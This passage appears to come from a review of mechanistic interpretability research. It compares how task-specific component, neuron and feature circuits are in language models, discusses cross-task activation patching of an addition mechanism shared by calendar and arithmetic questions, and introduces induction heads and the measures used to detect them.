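The actual results show a similar contrast. Reuse is the median over models and tasks, and the other two columns are means.

| Circuits | Attribution method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
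| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

A task's component circuit varies little between examples, but removing it harms the task about as much as removing another task's circuit does. Neuron circuits are far more specific to their tasks, but the neurons that recur across a task's examples are only a small part of what the model uses on any one example. Consistent with this, two tasks' component circuits overlapped by 0.56 on average under EAP-IG, while neuron circuits overlapped by at most 0.19 in any model, apart from the two ARC tasks (0.35 to 0.56).

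Setting parts to zero could exaggerate the damage to unrelated tasks. Hanna and colleagues warn that zero is an unusual value for most activity inside a model, so zeroing a part can disrupt everything downstream even if the part doesn't matter to the task. Li and Subramani therefore repeated the experiments, setting parts to their average values instead. The gap under EAP-IG was 1.6 points for components and 36.1 for neurons, so the contrast does not depend on zeroing.

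The size of the units explains some of the overlap. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and the circuits EAP-IG found in it consist almost entirely of these blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, an overlap of 0.85 or more. The control set is then also a poor match, because too few MLP blocks remain outside the circuit.

But the low specificity isn't limited to Gemma. In the two Llama models, attention heads made up 51% to 74% of each circuit, and the average gaps were still only −0.6 and 0.2 points. Under RelP, the Gemma models had gaps of about 13 points, while the other three models had gaps within about 1 point of zero.

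Li and Subramani also split each pair of component circuits into shared parts and parts exclusive to one circuit. For this test they kept only components that appeared in the circuit of every example. Removing the shared parts did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the parts exclusive to a task generally harmed other tasks at least as much as the task itself. These parts may be noise from the attribution method, or they may contribute to the task without being able to support it alone.

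### Addition, indirect objects and sparse features

Addition was the clear exception among component circuits. Removing the components found only in its circuit eliminated 95% of the models' accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks. Some tasks can therefore have distinctive components even when they share most of their circuit with the other tasks.

IOI was an exception, because removing its neuron circuit left accuracy on the task unchanged. The neurons that recur across IOI examples therefore don't seem to determine which name the model outputs.

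An experiment with sparse features suggests why. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to reconstruct a model's activity from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning, which would avoid one component or neuron having several functions. Li and Subramani used ready-made autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, with 425,984 features in total.

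When they removed the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples, the model still chose the right name every time. Removing the most important features for each individual example instead cut the right name's probability by a factor of at least 160,000 (12 to 20 units on a natural-log scale). They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example. A circuit averaged over many names could therefore contain many of the template features but few of the features that select the name.

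In other respects, the feature circuits resembled neuron circuits. Their average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model and at least 91% for components on every task. Most of the increase over neurons came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. The specificity gap, measured here as a share of each task's original accuracy, was 28.3% for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. Feature circuits were about ten times smaller than neuron circuits, but they were not both stable and specific. This result comes from one model, and the autoencoders reconstructed some of its layers poorly, leaving up to 53% of the variance unexplained.

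### Different methods find different circuits

Changing the attribution method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP component circuits overlapped by only 0.23 on average. Circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 when both were found with EAP-IG, and by about 0.38 when both were found with RelP.

This weakens any claim based only on an overlap figure. EAP-IG gives high scores to MLP blocks, so two unrelated tasks will share many components under that method. Comparing pairs of tasks can still be informative if the researcher uses one method throughout, because the same bias affects every pair. The necessity scores also suggest that RelP's component circuits matter less than EAP-IG's. Removing RelP's circuits did only slightly more damage than removing random components, which limits how large the specificity gap could be.

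Even a single method can return very different circuits for one task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin et al., 2026) searched GPT-2 for several circuits that perform IOI, using a method that learns which edges to keep and penalizes reusing edges from an earlier circuit. It found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. The two shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. For eight other benchmark tasks, the two circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%.

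In 20 searches on IOI, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues also found that edge attribution patching gave different circuits when they changed only the names in the prompts. They argue that a model contains many partly redundant mechanisms for a task, all active in normal use, and that a circuit search returns one of them.

The intact model may not rely on all these circuits. A search that can choose freely among 32,000 edges might find a circuit that works in isolation but contributes little in normal use. The test was also lenient, since a circuit only had to score one name above another. In another experiment with a different search method, circuits that only had to give the right answer overlapped by as little as 0.06 between runs. The minimum rose to 0.34 when the circuits had to reproduce the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Chen and colleagues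 think the stricter requirement probably retains edges that support the model's output in general rather than the task in particular.

Low overlap between the circuits for two tasks is weak evidence that the tasks use different mechanisms, because two circuits for the same task can overlap just as little.

### Infrastructure or reusable machinery

In Llama-3.2-3B, the component circuit that EAP-IG found for each task contained roughly 60 of the model's 700 components, and 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen of these were MLP blocks, half of the model's total. Li and Subramani examined the other three, all attention heads, by recording where each head attended from the last token on 16 prompts per task.

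Head 10 in layer 4 sent 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Such a head is called an attention sink, and this one seems to gather little information from the prompt. Head 18 in layer 15 sent 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, more than almost any other head in the model. It attended heavily to the digits in addition, the truth values in Boolean logic and the names in IOI. Head 21 in layer 9 divided its attention between the start marker and the body, and attended to the answer labels in the multiple-choice tasks.

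Shared components like these may implement a shared algorithm, or they may be general infrastructure. MLP blocks plausibly retrieve stored knowledge, adjust information about position and turn tokens into a form that later layers can use. If every task needs this work, we learn almost nothing about either task from finding the same blocks in two circuits. Li and Subramani therefore criticize earlier comparisons, including the 78% overlap between IOI and Colored Objects, for treating shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm. Their criticism applies more to the overlap figure than to the experiment in which Merullo's team redirected the inhibition heads, because that experiment tested what the heads do.

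Alternatively, the shared components may perform reusable operations, such as the retrieval and binding mentioned earlier, in which case we should expect a small specificity gap. The shared core would then be worth studying for its own sake, and the low specificity would reflect how the model works rather than a failure of circuit discovery.

Ablation cannot distinguish between these interpretations, since both predict that removing a shared component will hurt performance on every task. The head in layer 15 is some evidence for reusable machinery because it attends to different but relevant tokens in each task. But its attention shows only where it gets information, and the study did not test what information it passes on or how later layers use it. It also did not analyze the 14 MLP blocks, which make up most of the shared core.

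Stability across examples is also weak evidence of a learned, task-relevant operation. Li and Subramani measured reuse across public training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, counting only components that appeared in at least 95% of examples. Reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens of training, at 44% to 67% depending on the task, then fell to between 0 and 26% for most of the main training run. The model's accuracy on addition and the multiple-choice tasks remained near chance for most of that run. Its circuits were therefore most consistent before it could do most of the tasks.

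### Language and arithmetic

Edges are more numerous than components, and circuits of edges have shown clearer separation between tasks. Kisako and colleagues used such circuits to test whether five models process language and arithmetic separately. Studies of the human brain suggest that the two are largely separate, but some have found that the structure of an arithmetic expression can affect how people process a sentence that follows it. Language and arithmetic both have nested structure. In "6 + 2 * 5", a reader must group 2 and 5 first, just as they must group the words of a sentence into phrases.

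To look for a shared mechanism, the researchers designed two parsing tasks. In one, the model had to identify which part of an expression to calculate first, without calculating it. In the other, it had to identify the main word of the smallest phrase in a sentence, which is "students" in "many students study" but "study" in "students often study". The table gives faithfulness scores for Qwen3-8B circuits that each contain the top 2.5% of edges.

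| Circuit | Calculation | Expression parsing | Sentence parsing | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Expression parsing | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Sentence parsing | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

The calculation circuit recovered none of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement, and neither parsing circuit did well on the other parsing task. Kisako and colleagues conclude that language and arithmetic circuits are largely separate, even for tasks with similar structure.

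The separation is less complete in the other direction. The subject-verb circuit recovered 0.24 on calculation, the same as the expression-parsing circuit, although expression parsing seems far more relevant to arithmetic. A score of this size therefore seems to reflect edges that many circuits contain, and it is not evidence that the model parses an expression as a separate step in calculating it. The researchers suggest that models may skip this step and rely on memorized results or narrow rules, like those that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B.

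Comparisons with chance have the same problem. Hanna and colleagues (2025) found that nearly all the overlaps between their ten tasks were higher than those between random sets of edges. Tasks can easily exceed this baseline if some edges carry information that every task needs. A more relevant test of whether grammar has its own mechanism compares the median overlap between two grammatical tasks (0.15) with the median overlap between a grammatical task and a task of another kind (0.11).

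### Several mechanisms in one task

Neurons may recur so little within a task because the model uses several mechanisms for it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests this with 136 pairs of task variants, which differ in wording, complexity or subject matter. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did.

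Some of these differences appear even within what a person would consider one task. In Qwen2.5-7B, the connections that matter on the box task depend on the position of the object being asked about. The circuit for questions about the first object listed had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Edge overlap also fell with distance, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth.

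As a remedy, the study proposes grouping the examples before looking for a circuit. Its method records which edges have high attribution scores on each example, clusters examples with similar records, and finds one circuit per cluster. On a mixture of IOI prompts and repeated sequences in GPT-2, it produced seven clusters, each containing examples of only one task, without access to the task labels.

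Within a single task, the method worked best on pairs of variants whose circuits differed most. In the seven pairs where neither variant's circuit worked on the other variant, at least 87% of examples fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. In four of these pairs, the clusters' circuits also divided clearly between the variants. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than splitting the examples at random. The clusters are therefore useful hypotheses about where mechanisms differ, but they do not establish how many mechanisms a task has.

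This complicates the idea of a shared part, because two tasks' circuits may overlap in a mechanism that only some of the examples use.

### Partly shared parts in instruction following

All these tests alter a model's activity, but *Weight Patching* (2026) describes one that alters its weights. The test copies the weights of one attention head or neuron from an instruction-tuned model into the base version of the same model, then measures whether the base model's internal state moves closer to the tuned model's. The aim is to find where training stored an ability, since a part can be important during use simply because it passes on what earlier parts have computed.

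The researchers measured internal state using a direction in the residual stream. To find it, they ran the tuned model on prompts with and without an instruction and averaged the difference between the resulting vectors. They did this for six instructions, such as writing entirely in capital letters, avoiding commas or including a title. A head or neuron scores highly if transplanting its weights into the base model moves that model's vector towards this direction.

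For the capital-letters task in Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching found mainly attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching found mainly neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the heads severely damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the neurons recovered much more. This suggests that the heads gather and route a signal that the early neurons help to create. Such a head could appear in the circuits of many tasks because it carries whatever signal it receives.

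To test how specific these neurons were, the researchers took the 2,000 most important early neurons for each task, restored them in the base model and tested it on all six tasks. Performance usually recovered most on the task the neurons were selected for, with smaller gains on some of the others.

However, the six tasks may not be representative of instruction following, because the researchers left out other tasks in the same benchmark whose directions were too weak for the method to work.

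## Moving an intermediate result from one task to another

Researchers can take a value that a model computes partway through task A and insert it into a run on task B. If the model then gives the answer that task B requires for that value, the two tasks share a format at that point, and the model's later parts use the value in the same way whichever task produced it. This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than overlap, which shows only that both tasks use the same parts, or ablation, which shows only that both tasks need them.

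The inserted value has to be an intermediate result. Patching near the last layer would copy task A's finished answer, so the model would answer a question about months with "14". The experiment is informative when the model turns the inserted value into an answer it would not have given in task A, such as "February".

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. They found that, given the prompt "What month is six months after August?", the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. It uses the same addition step for weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock and ordinary sums such as "6+8=".

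### Finding the subspace that holds a variable

To insert only the sum, the researchers first had to find where the model stores it. This is difficult because a value may be spread across many neurons, each of which also helps represent other values. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this problem called distributed alignment search (DAS).

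They illustrate the problem with a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs "true" only if both are 1. Its two inner neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and the output is "true" if the neurons add up to more than 1.8. For the inputs (1, 1), the neurons are 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88. For (0, 1), they are −0.34 and 0.94, which add up to 0.60. If the first neuron held only the first input, copying its value from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run would change the output to "true". But the copy raises the sum to only 1.54, so the output stays "false". Rotating the neuron values from both runs back by 20 degrees separates the two inputs. Copying the first coordinate between runs and then rotating forward again gives 0.60 and 1.28, and the output is "true".

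In a language model, the right rotation is unknown, so DAS learns it. The researcher writes down a simple hypothesis about the task, such as "add the offset to the number of the month", and chooses one variable in it. The method then learns a matrix R whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 in the residual stream. The patching formula is

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

where h_o is the vector from the original prompt and h_c is the vector from another prompt. Rᵀh gives a vector's k coordinates along the learned directions, so the formula replaces those coordinates and leaves everything else in h_o unchanged. The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts R until the patched model gives the answers that the hypothesis predicts. For example, patching the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December, which is two months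 after October.

The measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches that produce the predicted answer. Feucht and colleagues trained each subspace on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested it on another 512, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. The best subspaces had between 8 and 16 dimensions, compared with 4,096 in the residual stream.

A subspace can score high accuracy without holding the variable the researcher has in mind. Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that seemed to represent, with 100% accuracy, whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". On closer inspection, it held the identities of the two words separately. Similarly, a subspace that appears to hold the sum 14 might instead hold 6 and 8.

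### One MLP block for four tasks

Feucht and colleagues trained separate subspaces for each task's starting value, offset and result at the last token of the prompt. In the three calendar and clock tasks, they could patch the starting value or the offset with 93% to 99% accuracy just before the MLP block in layer 18. Just after this block, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could patch the result with 85% accuracy for months, 94% for hours and 98% for weekdays. The block therefore seems to combine the two inputs, so the result's subspace probably doesn't just hold them side by side.

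Ordinary addition followed the same pattern, with 97% accuracy for the result after layer 18. But its two inputs were harder to separate beforehand, with accuracies of 62% and 64%.

This convergence on one block does not show that the model adds numbers in all four tasks. Earlier work had shown that language models represent the months in order around a circle, so the model might find the answer by moving around it. If so, "four months after November" should be as easy as "four months after January". But the model was right every time the month number and the offset added up to 12 or less, and only 68% of the time for sums from 13 to 24 and 31% for sums from 25 to 36. The researchers also couldn't reliably find a circle of months at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the inputs.

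### Patching between sums and months

The addition hypothesis predicts that a sum from one task will work in another. To test this, the researchers combined the result subspaces of the two tasks and patched within the combined subspace. After a patch from "6+8=" into any question about months, the model should answer "February", because 14 is 2 more than 12. With patches at layer 18, the model converted sums into the predicted month, weekday or hour at least 40% of the time. For months, the patched model was about as accurate as the unaltered model on sums of the same size.

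Patching in the opposite direction, from a calendar question into an arithmetic prompt, reveals the sum that the model computed for the calendar question. For example, a patch from "six months after August" should make the model answer "14" (8 + 6). The model gave the expected sum in more than 60% of cases, counting those where the answer was 100 too high, and it never answered with a month. The number depended on the sum even when the final answer was the same, as patches from questions whose answer is March gave either 3 or 15. The transferred value is therefore the sum before the model converts it into a month.

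The model had often computed the right sum even when it answered the question wrongly. For example, it fails on "twenty months after October", but a patch into an arithmetic prompt can reveal the correct sum, 30. For month questions the model got wrong, the correct sum appeared in 63% of interventions. Many of these errors therefore seem to arise when the model converts the sum into a month. Llama-3.1-8B is also poor at the explicit version of this step, such as "What is (6 + 8) mod 12?", though it does better on the calendar questions. The study did not examine how the conversion works.

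Weekdays fit the hypothesis less well. The patched sums were consistently 4 higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1, and the researchers had to allow for this shift when patching from addition into weekdays. In a later experiment, counting Saturday as 0 worked best. The researchers do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days.

These patches are better evidence of a shared computation than the accuracy gain that Merullo's team obtained, because the inserted value came from the model's own run on a different task and DAS had trained each subspace on one task at a time. Merullo's team used the right answer to decide where four attention heads should attend.

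### Numbers as points on circles

The model represents the sum in a format that earlier studies had found for ordinary numbers. A number n is a point on each of several circles, with coordinates cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), where T is the circle's period. To find the periods, the researchers trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a vector's entries, to predict these coordinates on addition prompts. The periods they could recover reliably were 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit a base-10 number system. These do not include 7, 12 or 24, the periods that the calendar and clock tasks would suggest.

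On the circle with period 10, the number 14 is four tenths of the way round, at 144 degrees. 4 and 24 are at the same point as 14. The circle with period 20 separates 14, at 252 degrees, from 4, at 72 degrees. Short periods help distinguish neighbouring numbers. On the circle with period 100, 14 and 15 are 3.6 degrees apart, but on the circle with period 2 they are on opposite sides.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account by the AI company where several of the researchers work, describes the addition as a set of smaller problems that the model solves in parallel. To add 6 and 8, it needs only the remainders for each circle:

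- Period 2: 0 + 0 = 0.
- Period 5: 1 + 3 = 4.
- Period 10: 6 + 8 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 4.

The longer periods then distinguish 14 from the other numbers with these remainders. This format may also explain why some patched answers were 100 too high. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 are at the same point on every circle. The researchers suggest that the model never needs to represent the hundreds in calendar questions, where the sums are small.

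To test whether the model uses these circles, the researchers changed its positions on them at layer 18. For "four months after March", where the sum is 7, moving the positions to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, this worked for all four tasks, although the probes had learned from addition alone. But the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural radius, and even then the method largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January". The circles at layer 18 are probably not the only thing that determines the answer, and Goodfire calls its account "compelling, but incomplete". The patches between tasks are stronger evidence because they inserted values at their natural size.

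### Twenty-eight shared neurons

The researchers next looked for the neurons in the layer-18 MLP block that write the sum. They measured how much of each neuron's fixed output vector d lies in the result subspace R:

ω = ‖Rᵀd‖ / ‖d‖

A value of 1 means that the neuron writes only into the subspace. For addition, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the block, scored above 0.4, a threshold the researchers chose by eye. At the same threshold, they found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

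They then set either these 28 neurons or all the others in the block to zero. The calendar and clock rows in the table cover offsets of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 neurons kept | The 28 neurons removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |

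Removing 0.2% of the block's neurons did far more damage than removing the other 99.8%, so disrupting the block can't alone explain the result. However, these tests altered only layer 18, and the 28 neurons depend on the rest of the model to supply their inputs and convert the sum. Accuracy also stayed above chance without them, so other parts must contribute to the answer. When only the 28 neurons were kept, most of the loss on addition came from sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the threshold excluded some neurons with long periods.

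The result held for some rewordings but not all. On a question about the time of a flight, accuracy was 39% in the intact model, 20% with only the 28 neurons kept, and 23% with them removed. All the tasks involved addition, so the study did not test whether the neurons also matter for unrelated tasks, which Li and Subramani's specificity gap would measure.

The neurons' activity shows how they could add. In Llama, a neuron's value is the product of two readings of the residual stream, called the gate and the up projection. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons mainly read the starting hour through one and the offset through the other. For example, one neuron's gate is active when the hour is a multiple of 5, and its up projection is active when the offset is 1, 6, 11 and so on. Each neuron writes to the circle whose period matches its activity, and the outputs of all the neurons with that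 period add up to a vector that points towards the sum. Removing just two neurons with period 2 moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

Each of these neurons follows a narrow rule, similar to those Nikankin and colleagues found in arithmetic, but together they perform an operation that works across four tasks. A mechanism can therefore be general even if each neuron in it follows a narrow rule. The evidence for this mechanism comes from a single model and does not cover subtraction problems, such as finding the month four months before July.

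### The risk of unnatural activity

A patch can make the model give the predicted answer by creating activity that never occurs in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, using vectors that always lie within a disc of radius r centred at the origin. Two natural vectors are (r, 0) and (0, r). Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other can give (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.4r from its centre. In experiments on real models, they found that DAS and two other common methods also moved activity away from its natural distribution.

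A patched activation can differ from those the model normally produces. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate a pathway that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how searching for a subspace to patch can lead to this problem. The search can combine two directions, one that tracks the variable but does not affect the output, and a dormant one that can affect the output but hardly varies in normal use. Patching the combination then changes the answer as predicted, although neither direction carries the variable to the output in the intact model.

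The same problem could affect the patches between addition and months, since they combine part of one task's vector with the rest of another's. But a dormant route probably doesn't explain the whole result, because it would have to convert sums into the right months and months back into the right sums, even though DAS was never trained on such pairs. The neuron ablations also point to the same block without inserting anything from another task, though setting neurons to zero can create unnatural activity too.

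### Similar shapes and matching operations

A model can represent information in similar ways in two tasks without being able to use one task's result in the other. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct tracks the distance to a target length. When the prompt asks for a ten-word sentence, three attention heads in layer 18 respond more strongly as the sentence approaches its tenth word. The model can also infer a target length from earlier strings of random characters in the prompt. Replacing the activations at the tokens that end those strings with those from a prompt whose strings had a different length made the model predict that length for the next string.

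The three heads' keys also represented length similarly for sentences, random strings and DNA sequences. For each pair of tasks, the researchers matched each length in one task to the length in the other with the most similar key, and a straight line explained 93% to 97% of the variation in the matched lengths. This is good evidence of a shared format, but the comparison between tasks relied on similarity, as the patches transferred lengths only between prompts of the same kind.

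Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, tested whether a similar format is enough for transfer. In their tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to move one or two steps forwards or backwards in an ordered cycle, such as weekdays, months, musical notes or letters of the alphabet. Seven of the nine tasks passed their checks for accuracy and circular geometry. For each of the seven, they found a small set of MLP neurons in layer 20 that could support the task with the layer's other neurons set to zero at the last token. These sets overlapped little (median 0.122).

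For each pair of tasks, the researchers ran the model on the target task and set the source task's neurons to zero. They then filled those neurons with their activity from the source task. The restoration score is

R = (M_patched − M_ablated) / (M_full − M_ablated)

where M is the right answer's logit minus the highest logit of any wrong answer. If the score falls from 3 to 1 after ablation and the patch raises it to 2.5, R is 0.75. Activity from a source task with the same shift, such as two steps forwards in both tasks, restored 0.651 more than activity from the same source task with a different shift (95% confidence interval 0.474 to 0.838). This average covers 42 directed pairs of tasks. Both kinds of donor came from circular representations, so a shared shape was not enough without a matching operation.

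However, it is less clear what the patch carried. The researchers compared the matching donor with two additional controls, a donor from the opposite side of the cycle and a random set of neurons. The matching donor's advantage over the average of all three controls was 0.252. If both averages cover the same comparisons, its advantage over the two additional controls averaged only about 0.05. A donor from the opposite side of the cycle should point to a wrong answer if the neurons carry a position on the cycle, so this small advantage suggests that they may mostly carry the shift to apply. This patch is therefore weaker evidence of a transferred intermediate result than the patches between sums and months.

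Pairs whose source and target circuits move points around their circles more similarly did not tend to transfer better (rank correlation 0.031). Only three of the seven neuron sets still met the researchers' standard on new prompts, and a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gave too few usable comparisons to test the result.

### Low overlap and compatible computation

Two tasks can have compatible computations even if they share few parts, because later layers read the residual stream, which does not record which part wrote each vector. If two neurons write in the same direction, a later head responds to both in the same way.

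The search for circuits can also make overlap look lower than it is. Desai and Pendharkar looked for the smallest set of neurons that was good enough for each task, so a neuron that contributes to a task may be missing from that task's set. Their transfer test used only examples where removing the source task's neurons affected the target task, so some of those neurons mattered to the target task even though the two tasks' sets shared few neurons.

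*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) compares how a model processes a description of what is in a box with how it processes a statement that puts something into a box. Both require the model to bind an object to a box, but the two circuits use largely different attention heads for some steps. When the researchers patched activity between the circuits one group of heads at a time, accuracy was highest for a group in which the circuits share few heads. This group seems to bind objects to boxes in both circuits, although it consists of mostly different heads acting at different token positions.

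Even within one task, structurally different circuits can implement identical functions, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports for Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The two IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found shared only 4.1% of their edges but had a component overlap of 64%. However, each circuit contained about 70% of all components, so random sets of the same sizes would have an overlap of about 54%. A test of transfer would be more informative than either edge or component overlap.

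### Carrying a set of heads from symbols to sentences

In another kind of transfer, researchers choose components using one task and test them on another. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, used artificial prompts to find attention heads that respond to the balance of evidence, then tested whether those heads also matter for ordinary sentences. One artificial prompt has 50 copies of the letter B and 150 of C, and another has 150 of B and 50 of C. Neither prompt has a right answer. The researchers measured how the change in counts shifts the model's preference between two answer words, such as "yes" and "no", and selected small sets of heads that account for the shift.

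The test with sentences gives the model 16 reports about which of two states is true, such as whether an item is open or closed, and asks whether one state has more support than the other. The reports use each state word equally often, with negations such as "the item is not closed", so counting words can't solve the task. Pythia-410M was right 77.2% of the time. Removing eight heads chosen using only the artificial prompts lowered its accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. The drop was 0.8 points for random heads from the same layers and 15.2 points for heads chosen using sentences.

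The heads therefore matter in both settings, but the experiment didn't insert activity from an artificial prompt into a sentence prompt, so it can't show that the two tasks share a format. Li and colleagues note that the heads might process evidence in both tasks or only help to produce the words "yes" and "no". Other results make the second possibility hard to dismiss. In the artificial task, altering the heads at the positions of the letters had almost no effect, while altering them at the last token had a large one. Removing a set of heads chosen with the answers "various" and "successful" also had less effect with other answer words. It eliminated 77% of the effect of the counts when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog".

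## Observing induction heads and when they appear in training

The studies described so far began with two or more tasks and looked for parts they share. Researchers who study induction heads instead begin with a part whose computation they understand unusually well and ask how much of a model's behaviour depends on it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning in large models.

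### The induction circuit

Take the text "Anna Lopez wrote the letter. Anna", and suppose that each word and the full stop is one token. An induction circuit makes "Lopez" a likely next token, even if the model never met this name in training. It uses two attention heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. The vector at "Lopez" now contains the information that "Anna" came before it.
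2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys from these vectors, so the key at "Lopez" also reflects "Anna".
3. At the second "Anna", the induction head's query represents "Anna". This query matches the key at "Lopez" best, so the head attends to "Lopez".
4. The head copies "Lopez" into the residual stream at the second "Anna", which raises the logit of "Lopez".

A little algebra shows how the first head's output enters the second head's keys. Let xⱼ be the vector for the token at position j, and let P be the matrix that the previous-token head applies to what it copies. Leaving out all other contributions, the vector at position j becomes xⱼ + Pxⱼ₋₁. The match between the query at the current position i and the key at position j is then

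qᵢ · kⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ W_K xⱼ + (W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ W_K P xⱼ₋₁

where W_Q and W_K are the induction head's query and key matrices. The first term compares the current token with token j itself, which matters little for induction. The second compares the current token with the token before j. It is large for identical tokens if W_K responds to the directions in which the previous-token head writes. Olsson and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition. If the match is 6 at "Lopez" and 0 at the other six positions, the softmax gives "Lopez" e⁶/(e⁶ + 6), or 98.5%, of the head's attention.

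A standard one-layer model cannot do this, because no earlier head has added information about the preceding token to the keys.

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, tested the role of the keys in Qwen3.5-4B. Their prompts contained two pairs of tokens, A B and C D, and ended with A. Disrupting the information about which token preceded B lowered the logit difference between B and D by 1.44. Restoring only the key at B raised it by 1.42, recovering about 98% of the loss. Across the models they tested, restoring the value at B or the final query recovered much less.

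The same behaviour can also arise through the queries. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a circuit in which the earlier head finds the first "Anna" and copies its position. The induction head then attends to the position right after that one.

### The prefix-matching score

Ordinary text is a poor test for induction heads, because a model may already know that one word often follows another. Researchers therefore use a sequence of random tokens and repeat it. Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026), in *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, used a start marker, N = 50 random tokens and then the same 50 tokens again. The prefix-matching score of a head is

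PM = (1/(N − 1)) Σₜ a(t, t − N + 1), for t = N + 1, …, 2N − 1

where a(t, j) is the attention the head sends from position t to position j, and the start marker is at position 0. The current token first appeared at position t − N, so the formula averages the attention to the token that followed it.

With N = 3, the sequence might be K, Q, Z, K, Q, Z. The score averages the attention from the second K to the first Q and from the second Q to the first Z. If these attention weights are 0.9 and 0.7, the head scores 0.8. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) repeated sequences of 128 random tokens and counted a head as an induction head if it scored above 0.3. They put the chance score at about 0.008.

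The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head to copy, meaning its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to. In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads had high prefix-matching scores but lowered that logit. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that a score covering both matching and copying was better at identifying the training examples that promote induction heads than a score for matching alone.

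Real induction heads also do more than follow the simple rule. In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Adam Scherlis of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research described replacing the attention patterns of heads in two-layer models with idealised ones. Perfect previous-token attention made up for 99% of the damage from removing the previous-token head. An idealised induction pattern, which attended only to exact matches and the first token of the text, made up for about 65% of the damage from removing the induction head. Allowing for matches on the two most recent tokens added another 10%.

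### The token-loss difference

Olsson and colleagues wanted to measure in-context learning without choosing particular tasks. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave it. If L(n) is the average loss on the nth token over many texts, the token-loss difference is

D = L(50) − L(500)

The difference is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the correct token is typically about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as probable at position 500 as at position 50. The choice of positions was somewhat arbitrary, but other positions led to the same conclusions.

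### Six lines of evidence

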